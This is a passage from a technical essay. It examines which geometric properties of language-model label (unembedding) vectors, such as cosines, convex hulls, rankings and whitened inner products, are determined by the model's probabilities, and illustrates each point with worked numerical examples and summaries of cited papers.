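The theorem would apply to two separately trained models if both had reached the best possible fit to the data and could represent the true distribution exactly. *All or None* gives two reasons to doubt that they could represent it exactly. A fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can represent, and softmax gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, although some sequences never occur in real text. The theorem also assumes that both models use the same list of tokens and have exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal probabilities can have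 very different vectors.

### Which relations among label vectors survive

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Any sequence of shifts and paired linear changes acts on the label vectors as an invertible affine map, because applying g → A g + v and then g → C g + w gives CA g + (Cv + w), which has the same form. So under the diversity condition, a relation among label vectors is identifiable if every invertible affine map preserves it.

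Suppose one label vector is a weighted sum of others, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Then the same weights work after the map:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(A g(y_i)+v) = A\sum_i w_i\,g(y_i) + v$$

The shift is exactly v because the weights add up to 1. Midpoints, positions along a line and membership of a convex hull (the region enclosed by a set of points) are therefore all preserved. Relations whose weights add up to any other number generally are not.

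The table below uses five labels in two dimensions: p = (2,0), q = (0,2), r = (4,0), s = (0,4) and t = (2,1). The map (x,y) → (x+1, 3y+1) takes them to (3,1), (1,7), (5,1), (1,13) and (3,4). The probabilities stay the same if we also divide the second coordinate of every input vector by 3.

| Relation | Before | After | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences s - r and q - p are parallel | (-4,4), (-2,2) | (-4,12), (-2,6) | Yes |
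| Ratio of those differences | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Position of t on the line from q to r | Halfway | Halfway | Yes |
| t is inside the triangle p, r, s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the label differences | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Lengths of p and q | 2, 2 | 3.16, 7.07 | No |
| Distance from p to q | 2.83 | 6.32 | No |
| Cosine between p and q | 0 (orthogonal) | 0.45 | No |
| Angle at p between the directions to q and t | 45° | 18° | No |
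| Nearest neighbour of p by distance | t | r | No |
| s is twice q | Yes | No | No |

Each surviving relation corresponds to a fact about probabilities. The difference s - r is twice q - p, so on every input the log-odds of s against r are twice those of q against p. Because t is halfway between q and r, its probability is always the geometric mean of theirs. Because t is also in the triangle with corners p, r and s, its log-probability is a weighted average of theirs, so t can never rank first.

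s is no longer twice q because of the shift. The angle at p depends only on differences between label vectors, which the shift leaves unchanged, so the change in that angle comes from the matrix. Centring the label vectors would therefore not make the angle identifiable.

The table lists the rank of the differences between label vectors. The rank of the label vectors themselves can change by one when the same vector is added to all of them. For example, (1,0), (1,1) and (1,-1) span two dimensions, but subtracting (1,0) from each leaves vectors that span only one.

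Without the diversity condition, even the relations marked "Yes" can fail. In the example with unused dimensions, b is halfway between a and c in the one-dimensional model, but the three label vectors form a triangle in the three-dimensional model. The relations are preserved only among the projections of the label vectors onto N.

### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or none

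Researchers have reported many linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the label vectors of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". *All or None* examines whether such a pattern, if found in one model, must hold in every equivalent model.

Equivalent models must agree on which differences between label vectors are parallel within N. *All or None* proves that two differences are parallel there exactly when the log-odds of one pair of tokens are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other pair on every text, and this condition depends only on the probabilities. The condition is demanding because it must hold even for texts where none of the four tokens makes sense. A trained model probably satisfies it only approximately.

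The paper's main result concerns relational linearity. Take any text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and append a query, such as "What is the written language?" A model represents the query linearly if it satisfies

$$f(\text{text + query}) = C\,f(\text{text}) + e$$

with the same matrix C and vector e for every text. The equation needs to hold only within a chosen subspace Γ, which would normally contain the differences between the relevant answers, such as "English" and "Italian".

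If one model has this property, every equivalent model has it too, as long as two conditions hold:

- Γ lies inside N, the subspace of label differences that affect the probabilities.
- The directions of f(text) that C uses to calculate the result within Γ lie inside M, the subspace of input vectors that affect the probabilities.

The second condition is necessary because anything outside M can change without affecting the probabilities. In the example with unused dimensions, t could be a linear function of some quantity in one model and an arbitrary function of the same quantity in another.

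Under the diversity condition, both requirements hold automatically, and the proof is short when Γ is the whole space. If B is the matrix that carries the first model's input vectors to the second's, then multiplying the equation by B gives

$$f'(\text{text + query}) = (B C B^{-1})\,f'(\text{text}) + B e$$

This has the same form with a different matrix and vector, so the second model also represents the query linearly. However, the entries of C are not identifiable.

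*All or None* derives a similar result for linear probes, which are classifiers that read an answer from f(text). If a probe on one model reproduces that model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to the query, then under the same conditions every equivalent model also has such a probe. The probe's direction may differ between models.

The theorem guarantees parallelism only within N, so it doesn't fully explain why plots of label vectors along their directions of greatest variation often show parallel patterns. Large differences in the unused directions would dominate such plots and hide the pattern, so these differences are presumably small in the plotted models. *All or None* suggests that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that training may favour some equivalent models over others.

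### How much freedom remains

The matrix A has d² entries and the shift has d, so an affine map has d² + d free parameters. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, that is 590,592 parameters, or about 1.5% of the number of coordinates in the label vectors (about 38.6 million). In general the fraction is (d+1)/k, which is about 0.9% for Gemma-2-2B.

By this count, the probabilities determine most of the arrangement. Suppose we know the exact probabilities and the label vectors of 769 GPT-2 tokens in general position, meaning that their differences span all 768 dimensions. Every other token's vector is then a weighted sum of those 769, with weights that add up to 1. The probabilities determine these weights, which together with the 769 known vectors fix the remaining 49,488.

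But an affine map can move any 769 tokens in general position to any other arrangement in general position. Those tokens have 769 × 768 = 590,592 coordinates, as many as the map has free parameters. Such a map could put them all at the same distance from one another, or give every pair the same cosine. Most comparisons involve far fewer tokens, such as the 20 in Miyashita's coherence score.

The new positions of 769 tokens determine the positions of all the others, so one can't choose every cosine in the vocabulary separately. Rotations and a common scale factor account for 294,529 of the parameters and don't change any cosine. The remaining 296,063, about half, generally change cosines.

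In a small classifier, the probabilities may not restrict the arrangement of label vectors at all. If a classifier with 10 classes has independent label differences, those differences span nine dimensions. The label vectors have 90 coordinates within those dimensions, which is also the number of parameters in an affine map. Any other arrangement of ten label vectors with independent differences can then give the same probabilities, provided the network can produce the matching input vectors.

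## Constructed examples: what cosine similarity between label vectors cannot show

Nielsen proves that for any two distinct label vectors there is an equivalent model in which their cosine is exactly 1, and another in which it is exactly -1. A shift can produce these values, but a paired linear change can't if the two vectors are linearly independent, because it keeps them linearly independent.

### Setting one cosine to 1 or -1

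Shifting all the label vectors has the same effect on cosines as moving the origin in the opposite direction, so the proof only has to find a suitable place for the origin. Halfway between g(a) and g(b), the origin sees the two vectors in opposite directions. On the line through them but outside the segment that joins them, it sees both in the same direction. Two shifts that achieve this are

$$v = -\tfrac12\,(g(a)+g(b)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = g(b)-2g(a)$$

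The first shift turns g(a) into (g(a) - g(b))/2 and g(b) into the negative of that vector, so their cosine similarity is -1. The second turns g(a) into g(b) - g(a) and g(b) into 2(g(b) - g(a)), so their cosine similarity is 1.

Nielsen illustrates the theorem with a five-label model in which a cosine of 0.8 becomes -1 and then 1. The vectors below behave the same way.

| | Original | Shifted by (-1.5, -1.5) | Shifted by (-3, 0) |
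|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (0.5, -0.5) | (-1, 1) |
| b | (1, 2) | (-0.5, 0.5) | (-2, 2) |
| c | (-1, 1) | (-2.5, -0.5) | (-4, 1) |
| d | (-1, -1) | (-2.5, -2.5) | (-4, -1) |
| e | (1, -1) | (-0.5, -2.5) | (-2, -1) |
| Cosine a, b | 0.8 | -1 | 1 |
| Cosine c, e | -1 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

For the input vector (1,2), b has probability 0.720 and a has probability 0.265 in all three models. With two or more dimensions, every cosine between -1 and 1 is possible. If the origin starts at the midpoint of the segment joining a and b and moves away at right angles to it, the cosine rises from -1, reaches 0 when the origin has moved half the segment's length, and then approaches 1.

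The equivalent models need not have enormous label vectors that no training run would produce. The shift that gives a cosine similarity of -1 is at most as long as the longer of the two label vectors, so afterwards no label vector is more than twice as long as the longest one was before.

The theorem is about one pair at a time. The other cosines also change, as the last row of the table shows, but they can't be chosen separately. A long shift brings all of them close to 1. No change can bring all of them close to -1, because the average cosine over all pairs of k vectors is at least -1/(k-1). (If the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum can't be negative, which gives the bound.) For the 20 tokens in Miyashita's coherence score, the average could therefore be anything from just under 1 down to about -0.05, if the differences between their label vectors are linearly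 independent and the network can represent the change.

The theorem also requires an output layer that permits the shift. An ordinary output layer with its own weights permits it, but one that caps the logits or fixes the length of the label vectors does not, and one that shares its weights with the input embeddings may not. The two label vectors must also be distinct, since identical vectors stay identical under any shift. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in a comparable way in regularised linear models.

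### Centred label vectors

Centring the label vectors removes the shift, and with it the ambiguity that the theorem relies on. Even then, a high cosine does not show that two labels compete for the same inputs. Nielsen's next example has centred label vectors, including a pair with cosine 0.8 that can never tie for first place and a pair with cosine -0.6 that can. The five label vectors below have the same property. They sum to zero, the cosine between a and b is 0.8, and the cosine between a and d is -0.6.

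| Label | Label vector | Logit for (3, 1) | Probability | Logit for (1, -2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 0) | 15 | 0.212 | 5 | 0.468 |
| b | (4, 3) | 15 | 0.212 | -2 | 0.000 |
| c | (5, 1) | 16 | 0.576 | 3 | 0.063 |
| d | (-3, -4) | -13 | 0.000 | 5 | 0.468 |
| e | (-11, 0) | -33 | 0.000 | -11 | 0.000 |

Labels a and b are equally probable only if the input vector is at right angles to g(a) - g(b), which is (1,-3), so the input vector must be a multiple of (3,1). For positive multiples, c scores higher than both, and for negative multiples, e does. Labels a and b therefore never tie for first unless the input vector is zero, in which case all five labels tie. Whenever a and b are equally probable, neither has a probability above 1/3. By contrast, a and d tie for first on every positive multiple of (1,-2), and each of their probabilities approaches 1/2 as the input vector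 gets longer.

The decision boundary between two labels is the set of input vectors on which they tie for first. It exists exactly when the segment joining the two label vectors is an edge of the convex hull of all the label vectors. In this example the hull is a pentagon with corners a, c, b, e and d in that order. An edge joins a and d, so they have a decision boundary, but a and b have none because c is the corner between them. Deleting c would create a boundary between a and b without changing either vector. Whether the boundary exists therefore cannot be determined from their cosine similarity, which depends only on g(a) and g(b).

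Invertible affine maps send edges to edges. Under the diversity condition, the same pairs of labels therefore share an edge in equivalent models, although the cosines differ.

A two-dimensional example probably exaggerates how often two labels fail to share an edge. In a plane, each corner of the hull has only two neighbours, but in hundreds of dimensions it can have many. The example refutes the claim that a high cosine guarantees a boundary, but it doesn't show how many pairs in a language model lack one.

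#### Average behaviour

Two labels that never tie for first can still rise and fall together. In the example, a and b are joint second on the input vector (3,1). Whether they usually move together depends on the input vectors. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors, the covariance of the two logits across inputs is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x)\cdot g(a),\; f(x)\cdot g(b)\big) = g(a)^\top\, \Sigma\, g(b)$$

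If the input vectors vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the correlation between two logits equals the cosine between their label vectors, which is 0.8 for a and b. Other tendencies would also be consistent with the cosines. For example, b outranks d in 71% of the directions in which a ranks first.

But if every input vector is a multiple t(1,-3), the logit of a is 5t and the logit of b is -5t, so their correlation is -1. If every input vector is instead a multiple of (1,-2), a and d always have equal logits, despite their cosine of -0.6. Real input vectors are not spread evenly. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) includes a plot of 10,000 input vectors from a language model, which looks markedly different from a plot of random Gaussian ones.

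So Nielsen's example rules out a guarantee, but centred cosines may still be a useful rough guide in trained models. Only empirical tests can settle that, though using a measure that takes Σ into account avoids the question.

### Label vectors of length 1

Another possible repair is to require every label vector to have length 1, so that a label can't win merely by having a long vector. Nielsen shows that this doesn't restore the guarantee either. For instance, take the three label vectors

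$$p=(0.96,\,0.28),\qquad q=(1,\,0),\qquad r=(0.96,\,-0.28)$$

together with three more labels whose vectors are -p, -q and -r. All six have length 1, and they sum to zero. The cosine between p and r is 0.84, but they tie only on multiples of (1,0), where either q or its opposite ranks first. The cosine between p and -r is -0.84, and those two labels tie for first on the input vector (0,1). On (0,10) each has a probability of about 0.47.

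When all label vectors have length 1, each label also ranks first on an input vector equal to its own label vector, since no other vector of length 1 has as large a dot product with it. If two labels a and b are each other's nearest neighbours by cosine, they tie for first on the input vector g(a) + g(b). Both get the logit 1 + s, where s is the cosine between g(a) and g(b). Any other label has a cosine of at most s with each of them, so its logit is at most 2s, which is less than 1 + s.

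In the example, p and r are not nearest neighbours, because q is closer to each of them than they are to each other. A reader could work this out from the full table of cosines, but not from the value 0.84 alone. Because all the vectors have length 1, their cosines equal their dot products, which determine the arrangement of the label vectors up to a rotation or reflection, and therefore which labels can tie.

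### Label combinations and rankings

The last argument works only if the label vectors have equal lengths. Nielsen and Grivas find that when lengths can vary, what the whole table of cosines determines depends on the type of classifier.

A sigmoid classifier switches a label on when its logit is positive. The possible outputs are therefore the patterns of signs that the logits can form as the input vector varies, and these patterns depend on the label vectors only through their cosines. Suppose that two sets of label vectors have the same cosines. Rescaling every vector to length 1 changes no sign, because a positive factor can't turn a positive logit negative. The rescaled sets have the same dot products, so they differ only by a rotation or reflection, and turning the input vectors in the same way gives the same logits. (With biases, one has to use the longer vectors that include the bias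 as a coordinate.)

In a sigmoid classifier with the label vectors a = (1,0), b = (0,1) and c = (-1,-1) from the original worked example, the three logits always sum to zero. The labels therefore can't all be on or all be off, which leaves 6 of the 8 combinations. Changing c to (1,1) makes its logit the sum of the other two. Six combinations are still possible, but the forbidden ones are now a and b on with c off, and a and b off with c on. Changing c from (-1,-1) to (-5,-5) instead leaves every cosine the same, and the forbidden combinations are still all on and all off.

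Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2024), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, show that three labels in two dimensions allow at most 6 of the 8 combinations, whatever the weights. They also trained a classifier for clinical documents with 8,921 labels and 50-dimensional input vectors. The correct labels for one test document were a set of seven that this classifier could not output for any input vector.

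A softmax classifier compares logits with one another instead of with zero, and here the table of cosines is not enough. Nielsen and Grivas display two models with identical cosines, only one of which can rank a certain class first. Their point is easy to reproduce by giving the worked example a fourth label, t. In one model t has the vector (1,1), and in the other it has (0.25,0.25). Both vectors point in the same direction, so all the cosines agree. On the input vector (1,1), the long version of t gets a logit of 2 and ranks first, ahead of a and b with 1 each. The short version gets 0.5. It can't rank first on any input vector, because its vector is a weighted average of the other three, which makes its logit the same average of theirs:

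$$(0.25,\,0.25) = \tfrac{5}{12}(1,0)+\tfrac{5}{12}(0,1)+\tfrac{2}{12}(-1,-1)$$

Both versions can produce 12 of the 24 rankings of four labels. According to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022), if the label vectors are in general position, the number of possible rankings depends only on the number of labels, the number of dimensions and whether the model has biases. With biases, it would be 18 here. The values of the label vectors determine which rankings are possible, and lengthening t replaces some of them with others.

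Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all *differences* of label vectors determine which rankings a softmax classifier can produce. A ranking specifies, for each pair of labels a and b, which one scores higher, and the sign of f(x)·(g(a) - g(b)) determines this. The earlier argument about signs therefore applies unchanged if we treat each difference as the label vector of a sigmoid classifier.

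This table is impractical to compute for a language model. The label vectors of Gemma-2-2B's 256,000 tokens have about 33 billion differences, which form roughly 5 × 10²⁰ pairs. The table also contains more information than the rankings require. The angles between differences include the angles of every triangle of label vectors, and these fix the arrangement of the vectors up to shifts, rotations, reflections and a common scale factor.

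For that reason, the cosines between differences are not identifiable, even though they are enough to determine which rankings a model allows. In the worked example, the earlier shear changes the cosine between g(b) - g(a) and g(c) - g(a) from 0.32 to -0.32 without changing any ranking. So an analyst who finds that these cosines differ between two models can't conclude that the models allow different rankings. The same holds in a sigmoid classifier for the cosines between the label vectors themselves and the label combinations the model allows.

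### Labels that can never rank first

The short version of t illustrates one way the probabilities constrain the geometry. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves that if a label's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, then on every input some label on the hull is at least as probable. The inside label can therefore never have a probability above 1/2, and often the limit is much lower. The short t is most probable when the input vector is about (0.31, 0.31), where it has probability 0.263 and a and b have 0.307 each. The long t's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1.

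Under the diversity condition, equivalent models agree on which labels lie inside the hull. Without it, they may disagree, but a label that lies inside the hull in one model still never ranks first alone in any of them, because equivalent models assign the same probabilities.

Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small language models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Exact methods were too slow, so they used an approximate test, which found 68% of the interior points in a ten-dimensional check, with almost no false positives. In a recurrent network with 50 dimensions, it flagged 6,155 words. They recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text. The 500 highest of these values averaged 0.004% among flagged words and 44.3% among the rest.

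The contrast faded as the number of dimensions grew. In a stronger 200-dimensional model that mixes several softmax distributions, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%. A word inside the hull can't exceed 50%, so an average of 40% over 500 words suggests that the test wrongly flagged some of them.

Biases can also break the bound in the 2020 paper. Demeter and colleagues argue that the bound still holds because a bias only adjusts a word's score by a constant. But if t, the label with the short vector, has a bias of 1 and the other labels have none, t ranks first whenever the input vector is zero. With biases, the relevant hull is that of the label vectors with each label's bias added as an extra coordinate. The biases in the model they checked were small, averaging -0.13 for the flagged words, so the error may have made little difference to their results.

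In the 2022 paper, Grivas and colleagues included the biases and replaced the approximate test with an exact one. For each label t, the test asks whether any input vector x satisfies

$$(w_i - w_t)\cdot x + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad\text{for every other label } i$$

where w is a label vector without its bias and b is the bias. This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve. Solving it for every token would have taken too long, so they first ran a quick search. The search starts with an input vector equal to the token's own label vector. If another token ranks first there, it reflects the input vector to the other side of the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. Only the tokens for which this failed after 2,500 steps, or ended outside the permitted range of -100 to 100 per coordinate, went to the exact test.

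Grivas and colleagues tested 150 models and found blocked tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models, but none in GPT-2 or the six models of the BERT family. All 13 came from one group of 32 models with 512 dimensions and biases. Nearly all the blocked tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems, so the researchers don't expect the translations to suffer.

Grivas and colleagues compared three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting weights. The quick search failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens, although the exact test showed that every one of those tokens can rank first. They take this as evidence that the starting weights alone can lead to very different arrangements of label vectors. That is probably right, but the search relies on right angles and on the direction of each label vector, and a paired linear change can alter both. The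 search could therefore need very different numbers of steps on two equivalent models. Under the diversity condition, the probabilities determine whether a token can rank first, but not how hard it is for this search to find a suitable input vector.

Blocked tokens are rare because in high-dimensional space almost every point of a random set is a corner of the set's convex hull, even if there are many more points than dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect none of 10,000 random label vectors to lie inside the hull once there are more than about 30 dimensions. So we learn very little about a language model's label vectors from knowing that it can rank each of its tokens first.

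Longer rankings rule out far more output matrices. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 complete rankings of the 50,304 tokens of Pythia 70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions, and tested whether other output matrices could produce them. After one training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122, the model's own output matrix could no longer produce any of the 100. The output matrix of a version trained on slightly different data could not produce the first 370 tokens of half the rankings. An untrained random matrix could not produce even the first 100 tokens.

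They conclude that the set of possible rankings is a signature of the model, and that any change to the weights changes it completely. However, shifting all the label vectors by the same amount, or applying the same invertible linear map to all of them, leaves the set unchanged, apart from rounding.

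## Measures that equivalent models agree on

Whether we can safely interpret a measure of label similarity depends on which models we count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in space. The paper describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The first measure below stays the same under only a few of the changes that preserve the probabilities.

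### Centred cosine

Centred cosine is the cosine between two label vectors after subtracting the mean label vector from each. Shifts, joint rotations and opposite scaling don't change it, but other paired linear changes generally do. In the worked example, the label vectors are centred before and after the earlier shear, which changes the centred cosine between a and b from 0 to 0.71.

Centring is enough if the architecture rules out all the other paired changes, as an RMSNorm with a single scale does. Even then, the centred cosines depend on which labels are included. Adding a fourth label with the vector (1,1) to the worked example moves the mean to (0.25,0.25) and lowers the centred cosine between a and b from 0 to -0.6, although the log-odds of a against b stay the same on every input. In a language model, the mean weights all tokens equally, including those that almost never occur.

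### The variance of log-odds

Another approach is to ask how much the log-odds of two labels vary from input to input. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}\right] = (g(a)-g(b))^\top\,\Sigma\,(g(a)-g(b))$$

The right-hand side is the squared length of the label difference, measured with Σ instead of the ordinary dot product. The left-hand side contains only probabilities, so all equivalent models agree on it, even if the diversity condition fails or the models have different numbers of dimensions. The algebra confirms this for each permitted change. A shift cancels in the difference δ = g(a) - g(b). A paired linear change multiplies δ by A and turns Σ into A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹, which gives

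$$(A\delta)^\top\,(A^{-\top}\Sigma A^{-1})\,(A\delta) = \delta^\top\,\Sigma\,\delta$$

Suppose the worked example has four equally common inputs, with input vectors (2,0), (-2,0), (0,1) and (0,-1). The log-odds of a against b are 2, -2, -1 and 1, so their variance is 2.5. The table compares this set of inputs with a second set, (1,0), (-1,0), (0,2) and (0,-2).

| Pair | Variance on the first set | Variance on the second set |
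|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| a and c | 8.5 | 4 |
| b and c | 4 | 8.5 |

By this measure, c is closer to b on the first set and closer to a on the second, although the model is the same. Anyone who reports a log-odds variance therefore has to say which inputs they used, and comparing two models makes sense only if both receive the same inputs.

The variance is zero whenever the log-odds are constant, even if a is always 100 times as probable as b, so a variance of zero does not show that the model treats the two labels alike. The mean square of the log-odds is zero only if the two labels are equally probable on every input in the set. It is just as invariant as the variance, because it also depends only on probabilities.

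Both versions weight all inputs equally, even those where neither label is plausible. For most pairs of tokens, both tokens are extremely improbable in nearly all contexts, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can vary greatly without visibly affecting what the model writes.

The correlation between two labels' centred logits across inputs is a measure between -1 and 1 that equivalent models agree on. The centred logit of y is its log-probability minus the average log-probability of all labels, which equals the dot product of f(x) with the centred label vector of y. The correlation is the cosine between the two centred label vectors, computed with Σ. For a and c, it is -0.89 on the first set of inputs and -0.45 on the second.

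To compare two models, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compute, for each model, every label's log-odds against a pivot label and divide them by their standard deviation. They exclude models in which some label's log-odds against the pivot never vary, since that would mean dividing by zero.

### Whitening

The log-odds variance requires a set of inputs. It is also possible to build an invariant inner product from the label vectors alone. The ordinary dot product of two label differences u and v changes when A multiplies both. To compensate, we need a matrix M for which uᵀMv stays the same, so M has to turn into A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. The covariance matrix S of the label vectors, with every label weighted equally, turns into ASAᵀ. Its inverse therefore changes in exactly the right way:

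$$(Au)^\top\,(A S A^\top)^{-1}\,(Av) = u^\top A^\top A^{-\top} S^{-1} A^{-1} A\, v = u^\top S^{-1} v$$

A shift changes neither S nor the differences. The same calculation works if centred label vectors replace u and v. Using S⁻¹ as the inner product is equivalent to multiplying each centred label vector by S^(-1/2), which is called whitening, and then taking ordinary dot products. If two models are related by permitted changes, their whitened vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection.

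The table gives four measures for labels a and b in three equivalent versions of the worked example.

| Measure | Original | Shifted by (3,3) | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Centred cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds variance, first set of inputs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Whitened cosine | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Unlike the log-odds variance, whitened cosines can differ between equivalent models if the diversity condition fails. In the earlier example with unused dimensions, the three-dimensional model's S has no inverse, but its pseudo-inverse gives a whitened cosine of -0.5 between a and c. In the equivalent one-dimensional model, that cosine is -1, and b's cosines are undefined because its centred vector is zero. The cosines differ because the whitening in three dimensions includes the third coordinate, which never affects a logit.

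Whitening is also only one of several options. Cain discusses it for a network's hidden vectors and treats it as a choice of coordinates that fixes how to measure lengths and angles. For label vectors, one could weight each token by its frequency when computing the covariance. The resulting measure would be equally invariant but would give different cosines.

### Why invariance is not enough

The whitened cosine of -0.5 in the table has nothing to do with labels a and b. To see why, put the k centred label vectors into a matrix X, one per row, so that S = XᵀX/k. The table of all whitened dot products, the Gram matrix, is then

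$$X S^{-1} X^\top = k\,X (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top = k\,P$$

where P is the projection onto the column space of X. An input vector u produces the centred logits Xu, so this column space consists of all the patterns of centred logits that some input vector could produce. Whitened cosines contain information about which patterns are possible, but none about which of them occur.

If k = d+1 and the label differences are independent, every pattern that sums to zero is possible. The matrix P then has 1 - 1/k on the diagonal and -1/k everywhere else, whatever the label vectors are. Dividing an off-diagonal entry by a diagonal entry gives a cosine of -1/(k-1), or -1/d, which is -1/2 for the worked example. In an image classifier with ten classes and independent label differences, every whitened cosine is -1/9, whether the pair is cats and dogs or cats and lorries, and this is true even before training.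 This agrees with the earlier result that the probabilities of such a classifier don't restrict the arrangement of its label vectors.

With more labels, the whitened cosines can differ from one another, but whitening still determines their typical size. The whitened label vectors have a covariance of 1 in every direction, so for any vector u of length 1, the average of (u·w)² over all whitened label vectors w is 1. Their average squared length is d. If we weight each label by its squared length, the average squared cosine with u is therefore 1/d, the same as for random directions. This also holds for differences between randomly chosen pairs of labels. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, a typical whitened cosine is about 0.02, even if the original label vectors were concentrated in a few directions. Whitened vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal by default, and only a large cosine indicates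 something unusual.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, arrive at the same inner product by considering the meanings of words. They point out that training affects the vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product. To choose one, they add the principle that concepts which can vary independently should be orthogonal.

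A concept is a factor with two values, such as male⇒female, as in the pairs "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen". Two concepts are causally separable if all four combinations of their values make sense. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of every two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

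Suppose, for illustration, that these four words are the whole vocabulary and have two-dimensional label vectors: (0,0) for "king", (2,0) for "queen", (1,1) for "roi" and (3,1) for "reine". The direction of male⇒female is (2,0) in both languages, and the direction of English⇒French is (1,1) for both sexes. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. The covariance matrix of the four vectors and its inverse are

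$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (1,1) by S⁻¹ gives (0,4), which is perpendicular to (2,0). The two concepts are therefore orthogonal under S⁻¹, and whitening turns the parallelogram of words into a square.

The vector (0,4) can also be used to change the language without changing the sex. Adding it to an input vector raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 4 and leaves the log-odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged. Adding the label difference (1,1) instead would also raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king", by 2. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that a causal inner product always converts a concept's direction among the label vectors into the matching direction for changing input vectors, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. This conversion is useful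 because pairs of words that differ in exactly one concept are easy to find, while such pairs of prompts are hard to find.

#### From separable concepts to the inverse covariance

In principle, one could collect the directions of many concepts and search for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch consider this infeasible because it would take too many concepts. They assume instead that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, learning the value of one concept reveals little about the value of a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The draw must be uniform because French words in ordinary text might refer to men more often than English words do.

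To see how this leads to the inverse covariance, take d concepts, any two of them separable, whose directions form a basis. Let M be a causal inner product, scale each direction to length 1 under M, and write the directions as the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality means that GᵀMG is the identity matrix. The matching directions for input vectors are the columns of MG, which equals the inverse transpose of G. By the assumption about random words, the dot products of these directions with a random label vector are uncorrelated. So G⁻¹SG⁻ᵀ is a diagonal matrix D, and rearranging gives

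$$S = G\,D\,G^\top, \qquad G^\top S^{-1} G = D^{-1}$$

The second equation shows that the d concepts are also orthogonal under S⁻¹. But M equals S⁻¹ only if D is the identity matrix. Orthogonality doesn't determine the concepts' relative lengths, so choosing S⁻¹ involves a convention. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) presents S⁻¹ as one example of a causal inner product.

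The argument needs as many concepts as the model has dimensions, and any two of them must be separable. A large language model has thousands of dimensions, and it isn't obvious that a vocabulary contains that many such concepts. If it doesn't, the inverse covariance is still invariant under the permitted changes, but the argument no longer connects it to meaning.

#### Tests on language models

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta. They estimated the direction of a concept by averaging the differences between the label vectors in its word pairs and, as their poster sets out, scaling the result to length 1 under the causal inner product. They found such directions for a variety of concepts and take the results as evidence that the causal inner product respects the structure of meaning. They also report that it satisfies the assumption about uncorrelated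 concepts. However, if the directions for input vectors come from the inner product itself, as S⁻¹w for a concept with direction w, the covariance in that assumption is

$$(S^{-1}w)^\top S\,(S^{-1}z) = w^\top S^{-1} z$$

This is the inner product of the two concepts again, so the check isn't independent evidence.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the 28 pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages, and three concepts unrelated to language, such as male⇒female. They took word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and Google Translate, and kept only single-token words.

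Each word pair's difference was projected onto a direction estimated from the other pairs, so that no direction was tested on the words that produced it. Most translation pairs had clearly positive projections, while those of random word pairs averaged about zero. The effect was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Most pairs of language contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal.

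Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality in high dimensions, so they look at the exceptions, which is a better use of the measure. These exceptions tend to involve related languages. Contrasts that share a language are bound to overlap, because English⇒French and English⇒Spanish, for example, both subtract the English vectors. The informative exceptions are therefore between contrasts with no language in common. Even then, part of the overlap may come from shared spelling, because a token such as "casa", which means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, has only one label vector.

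They also added these directions to the models' internal vectors. This moved the log-odds as intended for many concepts but had a limited effect on the text the models generated.

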